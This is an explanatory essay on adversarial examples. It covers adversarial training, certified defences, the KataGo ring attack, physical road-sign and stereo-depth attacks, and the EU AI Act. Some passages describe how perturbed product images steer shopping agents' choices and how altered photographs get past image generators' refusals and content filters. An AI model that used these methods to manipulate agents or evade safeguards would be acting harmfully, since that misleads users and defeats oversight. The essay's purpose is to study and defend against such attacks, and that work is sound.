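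Current multimodal models also do well on classic illusions if the question is precise. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on new drawings of 25 illusions. When asked a factual question, such as which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time, and Haiku gave it 13% of the time, or 3% when it could reason first. When asked how the drawing looked, the models gave the illusory answer between 71% and 89% of the time, even after the question had stated the correct answer. This is hardly a mistake, since the lines do look unequal to people.

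The models may have answered partly from memory. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models correctly called two circles in a famous illusion equal, but still called them equal after researchers made one larger. Watanabe's models could detect real differences of 10%, but only in drawings without the misleading parts, so that result doesn't rule out answering from memory.

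Machines do worse on less familiar illusions. In *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?*, Zhao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) collected 650 real photographs that mislead people at first glance, for example because a shadow or an odd angle makes one object look like another. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 61% of the questions about them correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 59%.

Illusions show that people can be fooled, but not that people are as easy to fool as machines. Most illusions depend on a special drawing or a lucky camera angle, and many change only the apparent length, shade or position of something. By altering almost any photograph, an attacker can often make a network give an answer chosen in advance.

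### A more accurate claim

Whether a change will mislead people depends on its size, the kind of network the attacker used to make it and how long people can look. Small changes designed to fool ordinary networks can reverse a network's answer, but people with time to look rarely misname the picture. At most, these changes shift close choices between two copies of a picture by a few percentage points. Larger changes designed to fool robust networks can alter what most people report after a brief look. Nobody can yet calculate a small change designed for a particular person's brain, so nobody knows whether one could do the same.

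## Can better training or larger scale remove the weakness?

Anyone who has a network's weights can calculate a change that fools it, and the network's developers can do the same calculation first. They can attack the network while it is still learning and correct it whenever the attack works. This is adversarial training. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues put it in its standard form, as one search inside another:

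min over θ of E[max L(f_θ(x + δ), y)], with |δ| ≤ ε.

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and everything after "min over θ of" is the worst-case test described earlier. Training adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as small as possible.

### Training against an opponent

In practice the two searches take turns. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give typical settings for CIFAR-10. The program takes a batch of photographs and gives each one a random starting change within the budget of 8/255. It then runs ten steps of PGD, each of which moves a colour value by 2/255, enough in total to cross the whole permitted range from 8/255 below the original to 8/255 above it. Finally, the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photographs. Those photographs targeted the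 old weights, so the program has to attack each original afresh when it comes round again.

The effect is easiest to follow in a classifier that only calculates a weighted sum. In the earlier example, a faint texture averages +0.02 in cats and −0.02 in dogs, and an opponent can shift it by 0.05. Each unit of weight on the texture adds 0.02 to the correct answer's average lead but lets the opponent subtract 0.05, so training pushes that weight towards zero. A feature that averages +1 in cats and −1 in dogs keeps its weight, because each unit adds 1 and the opponent can subtract only 0.05. The classifier becomes harder to fool but loses whatever information the texture provided about ordinary photographs.

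Most of the extra computation goes into making the attacks. If running a picture forwards through the network counts as one unit of work, an ordinary training step takes about three units: one to get the answer and two to work out how to change the weights. In Bartoldson and colleagues' method, the ten attack steps take 20 units, an extra pass over the unaltered picture takes one, and the final adjustment, which uses both versions of the picture, takes six. The total is 27 units, nine times the work of an ordinary step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times for adversarial training in general. Using fewer attack steps reduces the work. Reznik and colleagues set four ImageNet classifiers trained on three-step attacks against one another, and the classifiers' categories differed from people's.

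### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers proposed many defences that needed less computation, but most failed once someone designed an attack specifically for them. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed this in 2018 by examining nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of the nine worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Adapted attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, within the limits the defences' designers had set. The two defences that withstood the attacks both used adversarial training.

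Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the system classifies a picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero, PGD has no direction to follow, and the system appears to resist attack. But the attacker can calculate the gradient as if the rounding step were not there, follow it, and then test the altered picture on the complete system. The network behind the rounding is as fragile as before, and a change that moves enough values across a rounding boundary will still fool it.

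Other defences transformed each picture at random, which made the gradient different every time. An attacker can average the gradient over many random transformations and follow the average. In both cases the designers had tested their defence against attacks that were not designed to defeat it, a much easier test to pass than the worst-case test.

The RobustBench ranking is designed to avoid such false signs of progress. It excludes defences that only obstruct gradient-based attacks, and one of its four standard attacks uses no gradients. This has made it much harder for an ineffective defence to score well by accident.

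### A guarantee within a fixed distance

Randomised smoothing avoids this contest between attackers and defenders, because it provides a proof instead of a test result. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and gives the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published the exact guarantee in 2019. If the noise has a spread of σ and the leading answer wins a share p of the votes, where p is more than half, no change shorter than

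R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. The length of a change is its straight-line distance from the original picture, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve below which a share p of the curve lies. For 99% it is about 2.33.

In the proof, the noisy copies form a cloud around the original, and changing the original by some distance moves the whole cloud by the same distance. Suppose 99% of the cloud lies where the network answers "dog". The worst case is a flat boundary separating "dog" from all other answers, which puts the centre of the cloud 2.33σ from the boundary. An attacker must then move the cloud at least that far to bring half of it across. If σ is 0.5, the guaranteed distance is about 1.16.

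The guarantee holds against every attack within that distance, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. But it covers only that one picture, and it means only that the answer will stay the same, even if the answer is wrong. If the system classifies a malignant tissue sample as normal, it will do the same for every picture within that distance. The system also has to estimate p from noisy copies of the picture. Cohen's team used 100,000 copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that a guarantee was wrong. Changes such as rotating the picture or sticking something on it are usually far larger than R, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

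The guaranteed distances are also short. Cohen's team could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet pictures at a distance of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 150,528 colour values, shifts each value by a third of one colour step. The distance would have to be about 6.1 to cover every change within the standard ImageNet limit of 4/255 per colour value. Stronger noise would extend the guaranteed distance, but it would hide more of the picture and make the network less accurate.

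### What resistance costs in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, but models trained this way resist larger changes in practice. Bunzel compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with the best models trained without regard to attacks. The table shows the most robust model for each collection of photographs. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred categories.

| Photographs and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of best ordinary model |
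|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model gets one unaltered photograph in 200 wrong, while the most robust model gets about one in 16 wrong. A company that rarely faces attacks might reasonably prefer the ordinary model. But adversarial training doesn't explain the whole gap, because the best ordinary models also have newer designs. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank from 12.0 to 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet. For more than half of the CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

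The newest robust model in Bunzel's comparison dates from 2024, and the comparison leaves out some stronger results. AdvXL, the training method of Wang and colleagues, produced an ImageNet model with 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is almost nine points above the best in the table, and its clean accuracy exceeds that of the median ordinary model there (82.6%). On CIFAR-10, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a model with 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy. This model is about as robust as the CIFAR-10 model in the table and makes a third fewer mistakes on unaltered photographs.

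Ilyas and colleagues' theory predicts some loss of clean accuracy. Developers can partly control this trade-off through the training loss, which has one part for classifying ordinary pictures correctly and another for giving the same output when an opponent alters them. When Wu and colleagues tripled the weight on the second part, clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, to 70.69%. Training the larger of their two models for five times as long worked better, raising robust accuracy by 2.8 points and clean accuracy by one point. A network of a given size and training may have to trade one kind of accuracy for the other, but more resources can raise both.

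### A scaling law for robust accuracy

If more resources help, perhaps enough of them would solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, tested this on CIFAR-10 with more than 230 training runs. Because the collection is so small, they used image generators to make up to 100 million artificial ones for each run. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million adjustable numbers. The results fitted an extended version of the scaling law for ordinary training:

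loss = A·N^(−p) + B·D^(−q) + E.

N is the number of adjustable values in the network, and D is the number of training pictures. The exponents p and q correspond to b in the earlier law, and E corresponds to the floor, c. Bartoldson and colleagues also let B and E depend on how closely the artificial pictures resembled real ones. According to one of their fits, replacing their second-best picture generator with a perfect one would lower the floor from 0.56 to 0.48.

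According to the law, a developer with ten times as much computing should use a network about three times as large and about 3.3 times as many pictures. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. The team followed the law and matched the computing budget of the previous leading method with a network less than a third as large, and robust accuracy rose by about one point to 71.59%. With a larger budget they reached 73.71%, a record at the time. They had therefore tested the law successfully on new networks before using it to extrapolate further.

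In the team's longer-term forecast, robust accuracy should rise slowly and level off near 90%, even with unlimited training pictures of perfect quality. The team estimated that this is about the level of human performance, and that reaching it would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years of work for 25,000 of the best chips available in 2024. Their record model needed more than 10^21 operations, so reaching that level would take up to a billion times as much computation.

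The figure of 10^30 assumes that nobody finds a better method, and it extends the curve far beyond any run the team carried out. It is mainly useful for ruling out the plan of keeping the present method and buying more chips. The 90% ceiling is even less certain because it depends on the law's floor, which the team estimated for perfect pictures at 0.48 in one fit and 0.52 in another. A separate experiment with people makes the ceiling more believable.

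### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

The attacks in the standard test fooled the record model on 2,629 of 10,000 photographs. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify these altered pictures, rating their confidence in each answer as high or low. The three people then classified the original versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered pictures, so the attacks had made the pictures harder for them as well.

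Bartoldson and colleagues kept a picture as valid if at least two of the four people got it right, or if one got it right with high confidence. The remaining 727 pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. In one example, an altered photograph labelled "horse" no longer looked like a horse to the people judging it. The other invalid pictures were too unclear to show anything in particular.

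The estimates for people in the next table assume that they would have recognised all 7,371 altered pictures that the network got right.

| | All 10,000 altered pictures | The 9,273 that still fit their labels |
|---|---|---|
| Record network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Average person (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

A perfect score on this test is therefore the wrong goal, since a classifier could reach it only by giving answers that people would reject. This is to be expected from Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, in which changes made to fool a robust network also swayed people. But invalid pictures explain only about a quarter of the network's mistakes. People could still recognise what was in the other 1,902 pictures it got wrong, which make up nearly a fifth of the whole test.

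The 90.46% is a rough figure because it comes from only three people, all from the research team. Its close match with the ceiling from the scaling law could be partly luck. The figure also doesn't measure how well people would resist an attack aimed at them, because the attacks targeted the network.

### More varied pictures

Artificial copies of a small collection may be a poor test of what more data can do. Wang and colleagues trained on real photographs, including up to 1.3 billion captioned pictures from the web. To reduce the computation, they first trained on shrunken pictures with one-step attacks, then briefly on full-sized pictures with three-step attacks. They estimated that using full-sized pictures and the stronger attack throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

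The table shows robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with changes of up to 4/255, and the computing power used relative to the first row. The models also got larger, so the gain did not come from the pictures alone.

| Pictures added to ImageNet's 1.3 million | Computing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 13 million | 7 | 77.2% | 58.3% |
| 400 million | 18 | 80.5% | 62.2% |
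| 1.3 billion | 77 | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Wang and colleagues saw no sign of the gains levelling off. In one comparison, they changed only the variety of pictures, keeping the model and length of training the same, and robust accuracy rose from 54.7% to 56.1%. The larger models were also more robust to kinds of attack not used in training. Their largest model was trained only against attacks that limited the change to each colour value, but it reached 70.4% accuracy under attacks that limited the overall size of the change, about 14 points above the previous best.

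This is more encouraging than the CIFAR-10 forecast, but progress is still slow. Between the first and last rows, each tenfold increase in computing removed about a fifth of the mistakes under attack. If that continued, halving the remaining 32% would take nearly 2,000 times as much computing. The limit on changes to each picture is also half as large for ImageNet as for CIFAR-10, so fewer altered pictures may have stopped fitting their labels.

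Most large models get no adversarial training. The attacks on commercial multimodal models in 2026 suggest that large amounts of ordinary data do not protect them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested milder changes on 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests, which used no gradients, included random colour shifts, patterns of circles or other shapes laid over the photographs, inserted objects, blur and similar damage, and drawings and other artistic versions. People can easily notice all of these changes and usually still recognise the subject.

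Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often a change made a model get a picture wrong it had previously got right. This failure rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data, and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. But larger models usually train on more data, so the first figure partly reflects size. When the team estimated both effects together, the failure rate fell by only 0.46 points for each tenfold increase in data, and by 12.5 points for each tenfold increase in size. By that estimate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the failure rate by about two points if the model stayed the same size.

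The choice of images seemed to matter more than their number. The largest version of DINOv2, which learned without labels from 142 million carefully selected images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models came close but used about 155 times as many images. Many CLIP models, trained on less carefully filtered web pictures and captions, did worse than the size of their collections would suggest. However, these models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of DINOv2's advantage came from selecting the images.

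The training method made less difference than one might expect. Models that learned by matching pictures with text failed 27.9% of the time on average, those that learned from pictures alone 28.4%, and those that learned from labels 34.3%. The higher rate for models trained on labels is hard to interpret, since most of them were trained on far fewer images. One of them, a Swin model trained on 14 million images, failed only 16.8% of the time.

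Zimmerli and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by further training an older network, ResNet50, on photographs, half of which had shapes laid over them. The network learned to cope with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not with shapes in new colours, even though a person can ignore a red grid over a fox as easily as a green one. Six people, given unlimited time, recognised at least 93% of photographs even under the heaviest pattern.

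### A losing pattern in superhuman Go

Image classifiers may fail under attack because they are not yet good enough at their job, or because making them resistant reduces their accuracy. Neither explanation works for the board game Go. The best Go programs are already far stronger than any person, and a program that stops losing to trick strategies has become better at the game. Attackers also have much less freedom in Go, where each turn allows only a limited number of legal moves, than they do with images, where they can alter thousands of pixels.

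In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. The attacking program found this attack by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. It won 97% of its games against KataGo, even though amateurs can beat it.

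Letting KataGo search more before each move does not reliably protect it from the attack. The program looks ahead by exploring possible continuations, and researchers measure this search in "visits". It plays at a superhuman level with as few as 64 visits per move, but the attack can still win when KataGo uses ten million. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs with it, without help from a computer.

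Go players can easily explain to a novice how to avoid the trap, but training a program to avoid it has proved harder. KataGo's developer began trying in December 2022, by starting a small share of the program's practice games from ring positions. The new version stopped losing to the original attack. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers that beat it with a slight variation of the ring. They also tested two defences of their own.

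| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (version of December 2023) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions added (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
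| The same | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones in a position where the rules forbade it to take one back, although its input marked the forbidden move. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and of the newer ring to the practice positions. Three months later, the larger ring still beat the retrained KataGo more than half of the time.

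Tseng and colleagues' first defence repeated the contest that adversarial training runs inside each step. They trained an attacker, trained KataGo to beat it, trained the next attacker, and so on for nine rounds. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. But the final attacker found another variation, with about a quarter of the computing used for the defence. A separate attacker, trained from an early starting point with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds had given KataGo some protection.

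The remaining defence used a different type of network to test whether KataGo's network design caused the weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods and combines the results, and its developer had suggested that such a network might evaluate a large ring badly. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With enough search it played at the level of top professionals, but a ring attack beat it 78% of the time. Even the original attacker, with no further training, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the only cause.

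Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so the program doesn't learn what a ring is worth. This explains the original weakness well, but not why training on thousands of ring positions failed to remove it. People can handle the new variations that beat KataGo as easily as the first one. KataGo seems to have learned particular arrangements of stones rather than the general idea that a person would learn.

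The attacker had a large advantage in these experiments because it played KataGo repeatedly while KataGo stayed the same. Nobody has tested a professional under these conditions. But the attacks rely on mistakes that people don't make, and an expert can reproduce several of the attacks by hand, so the attacker's extra practice can't account for the whole difference.

Learning to stop any one known attack took little computing. Finding enough different attacks to practise on was harder, and in the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Tseng and colleagues therefore see more promise in producing varied attackers faster, training against a population of opponents, and building programs that keep learning while under attack.

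## Does deliberate fooling work outside the laboratory?

In the attacks on commercial models, researchers sent each model a digital picture in which they had set every colour value. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign has much less control, because the car takes its own pictures. In an example from Mathis Hammel's slides for the French security association OSSIR, a classifier labelled the digital file of an altered "speed limit 50" sign as a stop sign, with 97.6% confidence. When it received a smartphone photo of the same altered picture, it correctly labelled the sign as "speed limit 50", with 99.9% confidence.

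### What a physical attack has to survive

Distance destroys most fine patterns. Suppose a stop sign is 75 cm wide and the car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. From 50 metres away, the sign is only 15 pixels wide in the picture, so each pixel covers 5 cm of the sign and averages out any finer detail. From 10 metres away, the sign is 75 pixels wide and the detail reappears. The attack has to work at every distance in between. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a road test in which a vehicle approached two printed patches, taking about 144 pairs of pictures as the distance shrank from 10 metres to 2 metres.

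The viewing angle and the light on a sign change, and the camera adds noise and adjusts the colours. The attacker can't alter the sky or the road around the sign, and a printer can't reproduce every colour. Physical attacks therefore use large changes in a small area, usually stickers or posters. People can see these but may mistake them for graffiti.

Attackers also calculate the change for many views at once. Instead of raising the loss on a single picture, they look for the δ that maximises

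E[L(f(t(x + δ)), y)],

where t is a simulated change of distance, angle or light, and E is the average over many such changes. A pattern found this way works moderately well from most positions, rather than perfectly from one. Flat patches still have trouble when the angle varies a lot. *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024) covers a whole vehicle with a pattern for this reason.

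A pattern that fools the classifier may not change what the car does, because driving systems combine many camera frames before they act. Some also use radar or lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Researchers have attacked those sensors too, but fooling several at once is harder.

### Road signs

Kevin Eykholt, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues published the best-known early attack in 2018. They stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign, and a classifier labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. It made this mistake in every photograph from the stationary tests and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. But the researchers had trained the classifier themselves and knew its weights, and its output did not control a car.

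A year later, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported what it described as the first attack on a commercial system. Altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one car's sign recognition in real driving, although the attackers had no access to the system's internal workings. However, one car is limited evidence, and for years researchers mostly tested attacks on one another's models.

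In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They drove each car past altered stop signs or altered 25 mph signs and checked whether the dashboard showed the sign. They used three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt's team, and calculated each on two public models. Not every car recognised both signs, so this gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, and the team ran each one three times.

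| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's team, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| A second attack, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| A third attack, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, but both were stop-sign attacks on the same car. The 2022 attack had looked the strongest by far, and its inventors had fooled a commercial car with it, yet it failed every time here. Success on research models is evidently a poor predictor of which attack will work on a given car.

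Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks because the original teams had not released their code. On research models, the copies did about as well as the originals or better, so weak copies probably don't explain the failures. But the team drove only at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so the results may not hold at night or at normal speed. Their estimate that the tests represent at least 33% of such systems sold in the United States in 2023 is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, while they tested one model from each of four.

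Wang and colleagues suggest that many attacks failed because the cars remember signs. They showed each car a normal sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might recognise it. If the car has 20 independent chances to recognise the sign, and the attack has a 95% chance of hiding it each time, the attack has only a 36% chance of hiding it every time (0.95 to the power 20). Real chances aren't independent, because successive frames resemble each other, but more chances still make the attack less likely to succeed.

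But memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there. If a fake sign has a 5% chance of fooling the car on each attempt, it has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and the car would then keep it in memory. Wang and colleagues did not test fake signs on the four cars.

Memory can't fully explain why the attacks failed either. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six attacks on its stop sign recognition, while the car that two attacks fooled did remember them. Differences between the cars' models and the public ones probably matter at least as much.

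### Stripes that change distances

Some physical attacks exploit the way a system measures, so they depend less on what a particular network has learned. Many robots and some cars estimate distance with a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures, and the nearer it is, the greater the difference. In symbols,

distance = f·B ÷ d,

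where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the difference in position, also in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a gap of 0.3 metres, an object 10 metres away has a difference of 30 pixels.

To find d, the system looks for the point in the right-hand picture that best matches each point in the left-hand one. Stripes cause trouble because every stripe looks like the next. *DepthVanish* (2025) puts this in a formula. If C(x, d) measures how badly point x matches at a difference of d, and the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

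C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns)

for any whole number n. If the stripes in the example repeat every 10 pixels, differences of 20, 30 and 40 pixels all look equally good. The system may place the object at 15 metres, 10 metres or 7.5 metres.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes tests of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two universities in Japan. They found the weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching programs and in AI models. In a driving test, they projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a vehicle. The automated system behind it measured part of the vehicle as closer than it was, and the error was large enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no error sizes or success rates, so we don't know how reliably the attack works.

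Rampazzi says such errors "can also happen naturally", as with an evenly spaced fence. The same flaw therefore causes accidents and can be exploited by attackers. Her team's remedy makes the software recognise repetition instead of training it on more troublesome patterns.

Only some striped patches work. The Florida researchers report that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but in *DepthVanish* a patch with a plain repeating pattern had almost no effect. It was 7 metres away, and the system estimated 7.1 metres, perhaps because the patch's edges and surroundings still matched in only one way. Leaving gaps between the repeated parts made the attack effective.

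A second camera doesn't guarantee protection against other tricks either. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), researchers put a scratched glass cover over one camera of a commercial stereo pair and left the other clean. Part of the scene then appeared as a false surface much closer to the camera. An attacker would need physical access to the vehicle, but ordinary wear can also scratch a cover.

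### Pictures of products

Attackers avoid most of these difficulties when the target is a software agent that shops for people. A seller uploads a digital picture and the agent sees it on a screen, so weather and changes of angle don't affect it. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, built a mock clothing shop and asked agents to choose one of five similar products. The attacker could alter only one product's picture, by at most 8/255, and could not control where it appeared or which products surrounded it.

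Across four models with public weights, the agents chose the product 20.7% of the time when its picture was unaltered, about the rate expected by chance. After the picture was altered, they chose it 83.7% of the time. Writing "Choose this product" across the picture, which any human visitor would notice, raised the figure only to 35.5%. Asking the agents to reflect on their choice helped one model noticeably, but that model still picked the altered product 66.6% of the time.

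The attack was weaker on a mock site for booking accommodation, where agents chose from eight listings. Altering a listing's picture raised its share of choices from 11.2% to 50.5%. The picture filled less of the screen there, and the agents could also compare prices and ratings, both of which may have weakened the attack. An agent choosing between nearly identical T-shirts has little reason to prefer one, so a small influence can determine its choice.

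The most important limit is that the attacker needs the weights of the agent's model or of a closely related one. The altered pictures worked almost as well on three of four models that other developers adapted from the originals. Agents using small commercial models from Google and OpenAI chose the altered product hardly more often than the unaltered one. Seip and Hein therefore show a serious risk for companies that build agents on public models, but not for every shopping agent. They also didn't test a live shop, which might compress or resize its pictures. Compression and blurring made the attack much less successful, though an attacker who allowed for compression in advance could recover much of the loss.

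### Do real attackers bother?

Criminals may not find an attack worth the trouble, even if it is possible. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that actual attackers mostly use simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples a low priority. In a 2023 talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

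They also obtained data from a security company whose AI detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. Most of these pages confused the detector simply because they were unlike anything in its training data, so attackers did not need gradients to confuse it. The team examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

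The effort an attack takes supports the same conclusion. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible, the winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608. Both relied entirely on what they knew about phishing. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can likewise cover it or remove it, which works on every make of car and on human drivers.

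More recent work makes a similar case for other targets. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concerns software that detects intruders on computer networks. An intruder can't see the detector's gradients or send it test queries, and can change only certain features of the traffic without breaking the connection. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds that attacks on commercial image services fall short of the success rates of over 95% reported in earlier research papers.

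The phishing evidence is limited because it covers only pages the detector was unsure about. A good adversarial example makes a system confidently wrong, as when an image classifier labelled a panda a gibbon, so a phishing page that fooled the detector completely would never have reached the experts. On whether real attackers compute gradients, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

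A lack of reports is also weak evidence because many successful attacks would look like normal business. If an agent buys an altered product, the buyer gets a genuine item and the shop records an ordinary sale. If victims noticed and reported one such attack in a hundred, there would be about a 60% chance that fifty attacks produced no reports. A lack of reports is more informative for cars, because a crash brings investigators and a sticker stays on the sign.

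The number-plate sticker in Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* (2025) may be a real case. Drivers have always been able to hide a plate with dirt or tape, so the sticker would be an exception to the sceptics' rule only if someone computed its pattern to fool the software and drivers then used it on the road.

The sceptics' case also dates from before people routinely asked AI models what a picture shows. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that this practice changes the attacker's incentives. A crude trick is enough when nobody is looking at the picture, but when a person sees it and trusts the model's account of it, the attack works only if the change is hard to see.

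They used a basic attack calculated using only public models. In one experiment, they altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events and asked six commercial or public models whether the pictures were authentic. GPT-5.4 called the events fake 67.5% of the time, Grok 4.2 97.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6 37.5%. In a shopping example, every model they tested recommended a $440 watch over a $50 one, but after they altered the picture of the cheaper watch, every model recommended that one instead. The example used only one pair of watches, but the models tested included commercial ones of the kind that resisted Seip and Hein's attack.

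Attackers may be most tempted to use deliberate fooling to get past content filters, because they benefit at once. Three image generators refused every request to make cartoon versions of ten explicit photographs. After researchers altered the photographs, the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the type of change. Two commercial filters also let the altered photographs through.

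Zhang and colleagues also found limits to the attack. The models read printed text well, so a picture of a medicine box needed changes of 32/255, four times the usual size. When the researchers altered the photograph in a news article but not the text, the attack failed on every model. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack, as when Grok named a famous shoe brand for a picture of a worn-out, unbranded pair. Even the smaller changes can be visible in a sharp picture.

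They conclude that the era in which adversarial examples were an academic curiosity "may have ended". The hedge is appropriate, because in May 2026 they still described attacks outside the laboratory as something that might start. They showed that the services people use are open to attack, not that criminals attack them this way. But an attacker no longer needs special expertise or much computing power, so the sceptics' argument that attacks take too much effort is weaker for online pictures than it was in 2022, though it remains strong for road signs.

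### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires protection against adversarial examples, whether or not there is evidence that criminals use them. Under Article 15, high-risk AI systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which the Act describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

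These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and some forms of face recognition, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as toys and lifts.

Many of the systems researchers have attacked fall outside Article 15. The Act leaves cars to the EU's separate rules on vehicle approval, which are to take the Act's requirements into account, and ordinary shopping assistants are not on its list of high-risk uses. Face recognition is a more likely test of the article, since it depends on pictures and some people have a strong reason to fool it.

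Nobody can meet a duty to prevent adversarial examples if it is read strictly. Even the most robust classifiers still make many mistakes under attack on small, standard collections of photographs, and mathematical guarantees cover only tiny changes. Zhang and colleagues add that an attacker can keep trying. If a system resists 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

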